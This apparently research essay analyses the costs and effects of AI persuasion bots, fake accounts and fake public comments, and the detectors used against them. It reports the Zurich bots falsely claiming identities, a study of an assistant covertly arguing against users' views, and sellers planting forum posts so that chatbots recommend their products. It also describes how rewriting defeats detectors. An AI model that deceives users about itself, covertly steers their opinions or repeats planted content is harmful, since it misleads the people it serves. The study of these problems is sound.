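Most platforms text a code to new users to confirm that a person is signing up, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy*. Sellers use racks of SIM cards to receive these codes for anyone who wants a fake account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what these sellers charge to verify accounts on more than 500 platforms.

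| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification, July 2024 to July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Prices also vary by platform. The worldwide average was 10 cents for X and Instagram, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

Some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large seller and over 90 percent with another. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block. If a buyer pays 26 cents per attempt, a working account costs about $1.24 from the first seller and about 29 cents from the second.

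Either price is small per comment once an account has posted a few dozen times. The bots in a covert experiment on Reddit, described below, averaged 45 comments per account, so a 26-cent account would cost about half a cent per comment. The text is also cheap. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent about 5 cents on AI for a whole conversation. A 2022 study found that 200 ready-made fake comments cost about 10 euros. Ten cents per comment, account included, is therefore a fairly cautious estimate. That is still about 1,250 times what a spammer paid to send one email in 2008.

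### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta".

The researchers' anonymous write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?*, explains how the bots worked. They skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events. For each remaining post, AI models drafted 16 replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and it went up after a delay, usually of about 15 minutes.

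| Author of the comment | Share that earned a delta | Rank among regular commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Bots given guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 99th percentile |
| Bots given only the post | 17% | 98th percentile |
| Bots trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 88th percentile |
| Humans | 3% | |

Regular commenters were people who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. Profiling the poster added a small gain that could be due to chance, so a campaign could probably skip that step. Training on past winners seems to have made the bots worse, but that version used a single model while the other two used a mix of three, so the difference in models may explain the result.

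The bots also lied about themselves. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of their comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. In 43 percent, the bot claimed an identity, such as a profession or a traumatic past. While 4 percent cited formal credentials, 65 percent appealed to personal experience and 75 percent to outside sources. Earlier studies of the forum had found that most human counterarguments make no claim to authority. The comparison is rough, because those studies covered different threads and Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI model to label the comments. Nobody tested a truthful version of the bots, so it is unclear how many of their deltas depended on the false identities. If a large share did, a campaign that refuses to lie would be at a disadvantage.

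There are other reasons to doubt that the bots were six times as persuasive as people. The bots replied to 1,061 posts, but the write-up analyzes only 478 because the rest were later deleted. If the three groups of bots were about the same size, together they received roughly 70 deltas, a success rate of about 15 percent. Counting every deleted post as a failure would cut that rate to about 7 percent, although the human rate might also fall if counted the same way. The human average also includes hurried replies, while each bot comment was the best of 16 drafts. The comparison with regular commenters partly accounts for this, and the bots still did very well.

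Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the researchers didn't control for trolls, the forum's reward system or other bots, so AI may sometimes have been persuading AI. A delta is also a weak measure of persuasion. Posters lose nothing by giving one, they can give it for a minor point, and nobody asked them a month later what they believed. Some of the opinions also hardly mattered, as when a bot defended the seasoning of Costco's chicken.

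No user publicly suspected that the comments came from AI, according to the write-up. Reddit did better, removing 21 of the 34 accounts according to Alpert and Adams, though the order of events is unclear.

### The dispute over the experiment

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members in April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify going ahead.

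But their university's ethics committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules in full, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice wasn't binding. The moderators, quoted in Search Engine Journal, also complained that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had approved to personalized ones without consulting it again. In one prompt, the researchers falsely told the AI that the users had given informed consent.

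The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the study was valuable and the risks were minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

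OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness less intrusively, using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions and posting nothing. That method would have avoided the harm that most concerned Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Any covert campaign risks the same harm, which isn't included in the cost of running the campaign.

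### What campaigns pay for a changed mind

At 10 cents a comment and a success rate of 17 percent, a delta costs about 60 cents. But deltas come from a small group of people who have asked for opposing arguments, and a political campaign needs to reach people who haven't.

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues found that a three-minute video and a conversation with an AI each raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points, and that about 5 points of that increase remained a month later. They then estimated the cost of producing that effect outside an experiment.

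Chen and colleagues priced ads at $50 per thousand views, a figure they got from campaign professionals. They asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain outside a study. The median answer was 14 percent, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1 percent. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one changed mind per 2,000 views, which cost $100.

For chatbots, they paid to get people talking. The last column assumes that each conversation has the full 5-point effect.

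| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per changed mind |
|---|---|---|
| Ads on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment to each person | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies | $2.39 | $48 |

AI accounted for only about 5 cents of the cost of each conversation. Nearly all the rest paid for someone's attention, so cheaper AI would barely lower these prices. Finding enough people is also hard. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would change about 5,500 minds.

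The comparison favors chatbots less than it appears to, because Chen and colleagues discounted the ads by 99 percent and the chatbots not at all. With the experts' median of 14 percent for both, changing a mind would cost about $7 with an ad and about $530 with a chatbot that finds people through unpaid Meta conversations. Newer models would narrow this gap only slightly. In an August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI had about one and a half times the immediate effect of a campaign ad, which might cut the chatbot's cost by a third.

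Campaign spending gives a rough check on the $100 figure. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, American campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political ads in the 2024 election cycle. At $100 each, that would have changed 19 million minds, about one for every eight votes in the presidential election. This seems far too many, even if opposing ads canceled out and some of the money went to fundraising. So the true cost is probably higher, and the $7 figure is very hard to believe. If campaigns know roughly what they are getting, a changed mind is worth at least $100 to them.

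### The forum calculation

Chen and colleagues thought flooding social media with comments might be more cost-effective than chatbots, but they didn't test it. The next table gives a rough estimate.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a comment | 10 cents | Estimate above |
| Comments that get past the filter | 50% | Assumption |
| Readers of each of those comments | 100 | Assumption |
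| Readers who change their minds | 1 in 20,000 | A tenth of the effect assumed for an ad |
| Value of a changed mind | $100 | What an ad would cost |

If a thousand comments cost $100, and 500 get through with 100 readers each, they are read 50,000 times. If that changes 2.5 people's minds, each changed mind costs $40, and comments are a better buy than ads. With only 20 readers per comment, each changed mind would cost $200, and ads would be the better buy.

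A filter that catches more than 80 percent of the comments would make the campaign unprofitable. If the cost fell to 1 cent per comment, the filter would have to catch more than 98 percent.

The number of readers probably matters most. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A better model might double a campaign's effect, but getting a comment to the top of a popular thread could multiply it by 50. This would explain why people cast fake votes.

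### Why a private assistant is different

An AI assistant seems to solve the problem of exposure, because its users already read what it writes. To test this in 2026, Velez and colleagues built an assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used an ordinary assistant for the same period, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

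| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had encountered the subject of basic income, although the researchers paid every participant to have at least ten conversations a week. The researchers then added an economic news story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject. The assistant brought it up in about 3.4 percent of conversations.

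Low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Among people the assistant did reach, the estimated effect was 0.068, less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. One likely reason is that the covert arguments were brief asides. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Timing probably mattered too, because the researchers measured the overt effect immediately, while some people had last heard a covert argument weeks before measurement. Participants in the covert group were also somewhat more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it.

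A forum bot can search for threads on its subject instead of waiting for the subject to come up. Readers there have already chosen to read about it, and the bot can devote a whole comment to its argument. If anyone catches the bot, its operator loses a cheap account, while a company caught slanting its assistant could lose customers.

An assistant has the user's full attention and can build trust over months, whereas a forum comment competes with every other comment in the thread. People who open political threads also probably have firmer opinions than most. Forum bots should therefore be able to reach people interested in their subject more easily than assistants can, but each reader may be harder to persuade.

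### Posts written for chatbots

The peptide sellers in r/biohackers used the forum to get their products into the answers of AI assistants they didn't control. Koebler quotes the moderators' complaint that "companies are using us for AEO", or answer engine optimization, the term for this practice.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a good peptide supplier. The chatbot searches the web and finds a thread in which several apparent customers praise the same company, so it recommends that company. Nobody on the forum has to believe the posts, or even read them. The person who gets the recommendation brought up the subject and may be ready to buy, which was rarely true of the people in the basic income experiment.

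Suppose a seller plants 20 comments for $2, and a chatbot repeats their claim to 1,000 people. If one in 500 buys something and the seller makes $50 on each sale, the $2 brings in $100. These numbers are invented, but they show how comments that persuade no one in the forum can still be very profitable. The comments may not need to be long, either. Koebler later reported on research in which 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia could get AI agents to output spam or scam content fairly consistently.

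The practice extends beyond peptides. MediaPost describes brands as competing to get chatbots to cite them, with covert marketing on Reddit as one of the methods. The forum's members still have to deal with posts that weren't meant for them.

### How filtering changes the incentive to send

A seller who wants customers stops sending messages when a filter lowers the conversion rate below break-even. Two parties competing in an election, or two peptide brands competing for one place in a chatbot's answer, may keep sending them, because each cares about its share of the messages.

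Suppose a filter lets through a fraction *d* of each side's comments. If one side sends *m* comments and the other sends *n*, the first side's share of what readers see is

*d* × *m* / (*d* × *m* + *d* × *n*) = *m*/(*m* + *n*).

The *d* cancels out, so each side still sends *V*/(4*c*) comments, as it would without a filter. If the prize is worth $1 million and a comment costs 10 cents, that is 2.5 million comments from each side. A filter that catches 90 percent cuts what readers see from 5 million comments to 500,000, which is a large benefit to them. But the campaigns keep sending 5 million, so the forum fills up again whenever the filter fails.

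This result assumes that the campaigns' comments are the only ones that count. In a real forum, honest comments count as well, and they make a small number of bot comments less effective. Suppose there are *H* honest comments, evenly divided between the two sides, and the filter lets all of them through. Each campaign then sends

*V*/(4*c*) − *H*/(2*d*)

comments, or none if the result is negative. The next table compares the two versions of this contest with the campaign in the forum calculation, which earns money for each changed mind.

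| Share of bot comments caught | Campaign paid per changed mind | Each rival, no honest comments | Each rival, 100,000 honest comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Keeps sending | 2.5 million | 2.45 million |
| 90% | Stops | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| 98% | Stops | 2.5 million | 0 |

So a very good filter can end a contest for share if enough honest people are still commenting. It will discourage the campaigns much less if bots have already driven most of those people away.

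Filters can also discourage rivals by making comments more expensive. If the platform bans every bot after its first comment, each comment needs a new 26-cent account, which raises its cost from 10 cents to about 35 cents. Each side would then send about 700,000 comments instead of 2.5 million, even without any honest comments.

All of this assumes the filter treats both sides alike. If the filter lets through twice as large a share of one side's comments, that side wins two times in three, even if both sides have the same budget and the same bots. Together, the two sides send only 11 percent fewer comments than they would if the filter treated them alike.

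### Looking for a bottleneck

Spammers depended on a few banks that took a long time to replace. Phone numbers are the best candidate for a similar bottleneck in forums. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, calls the dependence on SIM cards a "choke point". His team identified only 17 sellers of verifications, and accounts were expensive in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo identification.

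Britain passed Europe's first law against SIM farms in April 2025, but a campaign can use numbers from another country. A Facebook account registered with a Russian number can post about an American election, and most readers won't notice. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, the sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling foreign ones.

An account's country matters more on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see its phone number. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of accounts from the country holding the election rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram. The researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. They think influence campaigns were buying local numbers, though they inferred this from the prices. Platforms that label each account's country, as X has started to do, could force more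 campaigns to pay local prices, but many sellers offer ways around the labels.

Expensive phone numbers deter bots best when the platform also detects bots quickly. A Japanese number at $4.93 adds only about 11 cents per comment if the account posts 45 comments, but the full $4.93 if the platform bans the account after one. This won't stop someone who steals existing accounts or uses a site that asks only for an email address.

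Companies that plant posts for chatbots to pick up have two other weak points. They need to take payments, so investigators could place test orders and complain to the card networks, as brand owners did with spammers. But an order shows only who sold the product, not who planted the praise, so a rival could plant obvious fakes to get a competitor into trouble. These companies also depend on a few popular chatbots. If those chatbots gave less weight to praise from unknown accounts, planted posts would earn less on every forum.

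Political sponsors don't need to make money from their readers, and a government may not need to buy accounts from sellers either. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, says state operations often rely on their own closed infrastructure, though he suspects they still outsource some of the work.

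## What has happened to forums and public comment systems

If bots were wearing down shared discussion, AI would write a growing share of posts, moderators would have more to remove, and real people would post less and accuse each other of being bots more often. Officials who ask the public for comments would learn less from them. Researchers have measured some of these signs, but all of them can have causes other than persuasion bots. For example, a forum may lose members because a chatbot now answers their questions, and the share of posts containing AI text may grow because people use AI to polish sincere posts.

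### How much of the text AI writes

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) ran an AI-text detector on 9 million comments posted to 51 popular Reddit forums between 2022 and 2024. Newer figures come from Pangram, which sells a detector. Its browser extension checked about a million posts that its users scrolled past on five sites in mid-2026, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. The table also draws on The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* for a figure on Reddit replies, and on *Synthetic Politics* (2025) for posts on X about the 2024 US election.

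| Type of post | Period | Share that AI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Long comments in r/politics | September 2023, the peak month | 1.3% |
| Long comments in r/askscience | July 2023, the peak month | 6.3% |
| Long comments in r/teenagers | February 2023, the peak month | 8.5% |
| Election posts on X | Around the 2024 election | About 1% of texts, 12% of images |
| Reddit replies | Mid-2026 | About 2% |
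| Reddit posts over 250 words | Mid-2026 | About 10% |
| LinkedIn posts over 250 words | Mid-2026 | 41% |

Political discussion on Reddit contained very little detectable AI text. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people go to these forums to express their own views and have little reason to let AI do it for them. LinkedIn had the most AI text. Pangram found that people readily use AI in professional settings, under their real names, and use it less on casual and anonymous sites. Most of the AI text on LinkedIn is therefore probably self-promotion rather than covert persuasion.

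A low AI share doesn't rule out an effective campaign, though. The University of Zurich's bots were active on r/changemyview during the last two months that La Cava and colleagues studied, yet the AI share there never exceeded 1.3 percent, the peak in r/politics. About 1,500 comments over four months are a very small share of the comments in a forum that size, even if they change many people's minds.

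The AI comments also did well in votes. La Cava and colleagues compared the votes for AI and human comments in 102 cases, each covering one forum in one month. They found a consistent difference in 26 cases, and AI comments scored higher in 25 of them, including r/politics in two months before the 2024 election. Readers may have liked these comments, but bought votes could produce the same result.

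### What detectors get wrong

Suppose a detector catches a fraction *s* of AI comments and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of human ones. If AI wrote a fraction *p* of all comments, the detector flags *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f* of them. The true share is therefore

*p* = (share flagged − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

The detector flagged 1.28 percent of r/politics comments as AI-written. If it never flags a human comment but misses half of the AI comments, the true share of AI comments is 2.6 percent. If it catches 80 percent of the AI comments but also flags 1 in 100 human comments, the true share is about 0.4 percent.

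To avoid false positives, La Cava and colleagues counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector was at least 99 percent sure. Lowering the cutoff to 95 percent doubled their estimate. They also left out comments shorter than about 190 words, which were three-quarters of the total, because detectors do badly on short text. The strict cutoff lowered the estimate, but leaving out short comments may have raised it, because Pangram finds less AI writing in shorter posts.

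Pangram estimates its false positive rate at one in 10,000, which would make almost no difference to a figure of 10 percent. Its sample is a bigger problem, because it includes only people who installed an AI detector and agreed to share their data. Pangram's chief executive thinks these people avoid AI posts more than most people do, so the true shares may be higher.

Estimates of how much AI text is on the web vary with the method. A Pew Research Center study, described by Fortune (2026), found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of web pages collected in July 2026 and on about 2 percent of pages from five years earlier. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so many of the earlier pages flagged were probably false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 24 percent for August 2026, after correcting for false positives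 and false negatives and counting text that AI had only edited.

Comments may be the hardest text to check for AI writing. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested the detector that La Cava and colleagues had used. Given one human comment and one written by GPT-4o, it rated the AI comment as more machine-like 79 percent of the time. For three other models, the rate was only 55 to 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. La Cava's comments were longer, which should have made detection easier. But much of the arguing on Reddit happens in comments, so the evidence that bots are rare in political forums comes from text in which detectors often miss them.

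### Whether people are leaving

Ibrahim and Zaki also tested whether people stopped asking each other for help once ChatGPT could answer. They compared 26 Reddit forums that give practical advice, such as r/legaladvice, with 90 hobby forums, such as r/knitting, where a chatbot is less of a substitute. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice forums rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby forums. The rise could be chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent.

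AI posts could have hidden a loss of human posts. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that by 2024–25 the AI share of posts had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice forums than in the hobby forums. The difference would have had to be about 5 points to hide the 8 percent decline that an earlier study of Reddit reported.

Posts in forums for idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, fell by 18 percent relative to the hobby forums after ChatGPT's release. But they had been falling at about that rate for at least five years, so a researcher could easily blame AI for an older trend.

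So Reddit as a whole hasn't emptied out. But the study didn't include any political forums, so it can't show whether bots drove people away from them. It also counts posts, and the total could stay the same even if thoughtful members left and others posted more.

Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that fears about AI's influence will probably outstrip reality, because most people will keep reading little political news and it is hard to change public opinion durably on a large scale. The pattern of AI text on the web partly supports them, since much of it is in places that few people visit. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5 percent of pages from the sites with the fewest important links to them, and on 11.6 percent of pages from the most central sites.

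Their argument is less reassuring for moderators and government officials, who have to read every comment they receive, whether or not it is persuasive. Fortune (2026) reports that LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day. Such counts are hard to interpret because they also rise when a filter improves. Still, few forums could afford a filter that works at that scale.

### Digg

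Digg was a popular site in the 2000s where users posted links and voted on them. Its founder, Kevin Rose, bought it back in 2025 and planned a new version with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. The new version opened to the public on January 14, 2026, according to TechSpot (2026), and closed two months later.

Digg blamed bots in its closing letter, *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026). Spammers had noticed that Google still ranked links from Digg highly, and they arrived within hours of the launch. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but couldn't keep up. The chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that a community platform has lost its foundation when its votes and comments can't be trusted.

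The letter also says Digg failed partly because people were loyal to the communities they already had elsewhere and Digg couldn't get them to move. Digg had just laid off much of its staff, so it had an obvious motive to emphasize a problem that "isn't just a Digg problem". In Set Side B's *DiggDead*, a frequent commenter on the site agrees that there were AI bots but remembers other problems, including people working together to push the site to the political right and Digg's own AI summaries, which the commenter came to resent.

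Bots clearly did serious damage at Digg, but the spammers the letter describes wanted better search rankings and had no need to change anyone's opinion. Like the peptide sellers in r/biohackers, they used a forum to reach an audience elsewhere, which made the forum worse for its members.

Digg returned in May as a site that collects news about AI. ChatAI's *Digg Returns With a New Mission* (2026) reports that it has moved away from user discussion. According to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, the site follows 1,000 prominent people in AI on X, with OpenAI's Sam Altman ranked first. This fits the shift of attention toward celebrities that Schroeder and colleagues predicted.

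### Suspicion

Researchers know much less about trust than about the amount of AI text. The best evidence on whether people can spot AI-generated content is about pictures, video and sound. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studied 7,945 posts in r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members decide together whether something is real. According to its title, individuals can't reliably tell, but a group may be able to. Members come to the forum to make these judgments, and anyone who calls an item AI-generated must explain why. Checking every comment this way would leave a political forum little time to discuss politics.

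When bots are rare, even a reader who is good at spotting them will mostly suspect real people. Suppose AI writes 20 of every 1,000 replies, about the rate Pangram found on Reddit, and a reader judges both human and AI replies correctly 80 percent of the time. She correctly suspects 16 AI replies and wrongly suspects 196 human ones, so 92 percent of her suspicions are wrong.

An accurate detector would do much better, but it can change how people treat each other. In *How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less*, Watkins describes how users of the newsletter site Substack began "Pangramming" one another, which meant publicly accusing people of using AI based on a Pangram score. Detectors may also misjudge some groups more often than others. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an older detector flagged 1.9 percent of Reddit posts by people who were probably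 autistic and 1.5 percent of posts by other users. Some of the flagged posts may have come from AI, so the difference may not be due to detector errors.

Operators can also make bots seem less suspicious. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies made people rate it 7.5 points more human-like, but also removed its lead over coached debaters. In a private chat, an operator therefore has to choose between a bot that seems human and one that is more persuasive. On a forum, where short, slow replies are normal, making a bot seem human should reduce its persuasiveness less, and nobody publicly suspected the Zurich bots.

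People discount some kinds of messages more than others when they know AI wrote them. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study in which people found a supportive message less helpful once they knew it came from AI. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling a persuasive message as AI-generated hasn't been found to make it less persuasive. Widespread suspicion that posts are AI-generated could therefore hurt a grief forum, where members want to hear from another person, while doing little to protect people from political bots.

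There is little direct evidence on whether suspicion makes people post less. The steady number of posts in Reddit's advice forums suggests that suspicion hadn't had a large effect there by 2025. Those forums may be a poor guide to political discussion, since practical advice is easier to check than political claims.

### Public comments before AI

Government consultations provide clearer cases than forums, because officials keep the comments and investigators can ask the supposed authors whether they wrote them.

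In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped American internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received about 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that submitted 8.5 million comments in favor of repeal, many in the names of real people who knew nothing about it. A 19-year-old college student submitted 7.7 million against repeal under invented names.

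The two largest batches of fake comments roughly canceled out, but fake comments outnumbered real ones overall by more than four to one. To find out what people actually thought, Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, set aside the form letters and duplicates, which left about 800,000 comments. Of these, 99.7 percent opposed repealing the net neutrality rules, which the FCC repealed anyway. People who write their own comments may not represent the public, but their near-unanimity was not visible in the totals.

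Singel's method worked because the fakes were mostly copies. A campaign with a language model could word all 8.5 million comments differently.

### The Southern California air rules

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas heaters in much of Southern California. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing them, which a spokesperson called "an unusually high number" in SEJ's *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*

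A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which GovTech reprinted, used public records to trace the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. The district's staff confirmed this. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the campaign. When staff contacted a sample of the supposed authors, at least three said they hadn't written to the agency, according to CleanTechnica (2026). Environmental groups have asked California's attorney general to investigate.

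Three denials show that some people's names were on comments they knew nothing about, but not how many. Others may have agreed to a message that CiviClick drafted, just as people have long signed form letters. AI's role is also less certain than some coverage suggests. Planning Magazine says only that an AI platform "may have helped generate" the emails.

It is also hard to tell whether the comments changed the result. One different vote would have produced a tie, and most of the board's members are local elected officials, who have reason to care how many constituents object. But they also heard from businesses and residents in other ways. Either way, officials received thousands of messages that they now can't rely on as evidence of what residents thought.

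There are reports of similar problems elsewhere. CleanTechnica mentions allegations against CiviClick over gas projects in North Carolina, and SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several communities receiving large numbers of apparently fake comments against renewable energy. These campaigns are one-sided, so they don't show what happens when rival campaigns respond to each other.

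### When officials count comments

Until September 2026, a campaign could make itself look popular without AI on Regulations.gov, the US government's main site for public comments. Anyone who attached a file to a comment could say how many people it represented, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal and raised its total from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on another proposal, about federal grants, that had actually received about 164,000.

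US law doesn't require federal agencies to consider how many comments they get. Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who used to read such comments, say in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law focuses on the substance of each distinct argument. Flooding an agency with copies should therefore achieve little, although it can bury the few comments that contain useful information. AI makes these floods harder to handle because it can give thousands of comments the specific details that officials look for.

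Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out in *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier on Security, February 2026) that this ability also helps ordinary people. Agencies have always been able to dismiss general comments easily, and most citizens don't have time to learn the details of a rule and explain how it would affect them. AI makes this easy. They cite an estimate that people used AI for a fifth of submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2025. A filter that rejected all AI-written comments would block many of these people's comments along with the fake ones.

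But officials still have to read what these people send. About half of the emails that one senior Labour Party caseworker in Britain sees now involve AI, up from a small number in 2024, and the caseworker says this has made them harder to deal with (Kommersant 2026, summarizing *The Guardian*). Researchers call the problem *agentic flooding*, and *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) collects cases of it. Most of these senders presumably have a real complaint, but they add to the same backlog as a fake campaign would, and banning persuasion bots would not reduce it.

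Schneier and Sanders describe the result as an arms race, in which people use AI to write comments and agencies need AI to get through them. They worry most that officials will use AI to dismiss what people write. An AI that sorted 20,000 comments by argument could help officials find the 50 worth reading closely, while one that only drafted polite replies would not help them learn what people had written. Former officials also warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that courts may overturn government actions that relied on AI.

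## Which email defences carry over to forums

Digg couldn't keep bots out, while Gmail blocks nearly all of a much larger volume of spam. This is partly because Gmail has more money and data, and partly because some email checks depend on features of spam that persuasion in a forum doesn't share.

### What the words reveal

Words are useful evidence in email because spammers have to name what they are selling. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, one word made a message 20 times as likely to be spam. A comment planted to oppose a housing plan will mention traffic and rents, but so will a sincere one. Each word therefore multiplies the odds that the comment was planted by roughly 1, and the filter's estimate barely changes. Blocking those words anyway would silence one side of the argument.

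Covert advertising is a partial exception, because a peptide seller eventually has to mention peptides. But people with honest questions about peptides have to mention them too, so the moderators of r/biohackers ended up banning the whole subject.

AI-text detectors instead look for slight statistical patterns in language models' writing, such as a higher share of predictable words. Suppose each word in a text is, on average, 1.02 times as likely to come from an AI as from a person. If the words were independent, 200 of them would multiply the odds that the text is AI-written by about 52, but 30 would multiply them by only 1.8. This is one reason detectors work poorly on short comments.

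Even a good detector flags many human posts by mistake when most posts are human. Suppose a forum gets 100,000 posts and bots write 5 percent of them. A detector that catches 90 percent of the bots' posts flags 4,500 of them. If it also flags 1 percent of the 95,000 human posts, that adds 950. About 17 percent of the flagged posts (950 out of 5,450) are human.

The next table shows how this share changes with the number of bots and the false positive rate, assuming the detector still catches 90 percent of bot posts.

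| Share of posts that bots write | 1 in 100 human posts flagged | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% of flagged posts are human | 2% | 0.2% |
| 2.5% | 30% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 69% | 18% | 2% |

The middle row may be closest to Reddit. La Cava and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote about 2.5 percent of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024, although some of those posts came from people who used AI but weren't part of a campaign.

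### How accurate detectors are now

The best commercial detectors do very well on text straight from a model. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, including Reddit posts, and neither made a mistake. But with only 200 human texts, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.5 percent.

The two detectors agree less often on articles that newspapers have published. Of the 500 articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classed 108 as human. The reverse disagreement was much rarer, at 10 in 500.

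A detector's false positive rate also depends on its settings. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran both detectors on essays applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, so any AI label was almost certainly wrong. Both made very few errors, but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers accepted less confident results and also counted essays it labeled "mixed". In the table above, a tenfold rise moves a forum one column to the left.

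Detectors do much worse when AI rewrites an existing text. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a test of two freely available detectors, set to flag 1 percent of human texts. They caught 91 to 94 percent of the texts that a model had generated directly, but only 15 to 31 percent of the human texts that a model had rewritten. If a forum's detector caught bots at that lower rate, 38 to 56 percent of the posts it flagged would be written by people in the example where bots write 5 percent of posts.

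Commercial detectors have a similar weakness. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), software that rewrites text to seem more human brought Pangram's average score close to zero. The correlation between Pangram's scores and GPTZero's fell from 0.74 to 0.19 on the recent texts, so a second detector would have helped little. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that AI-written social media posts are also much harder to detect when the model has had extra training on real posts.

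A campaign has good reason to take such precautions, but someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a sincere comment usually doesn't. A forum that relied on AI detection might therefore catch mostly sincere commenters.

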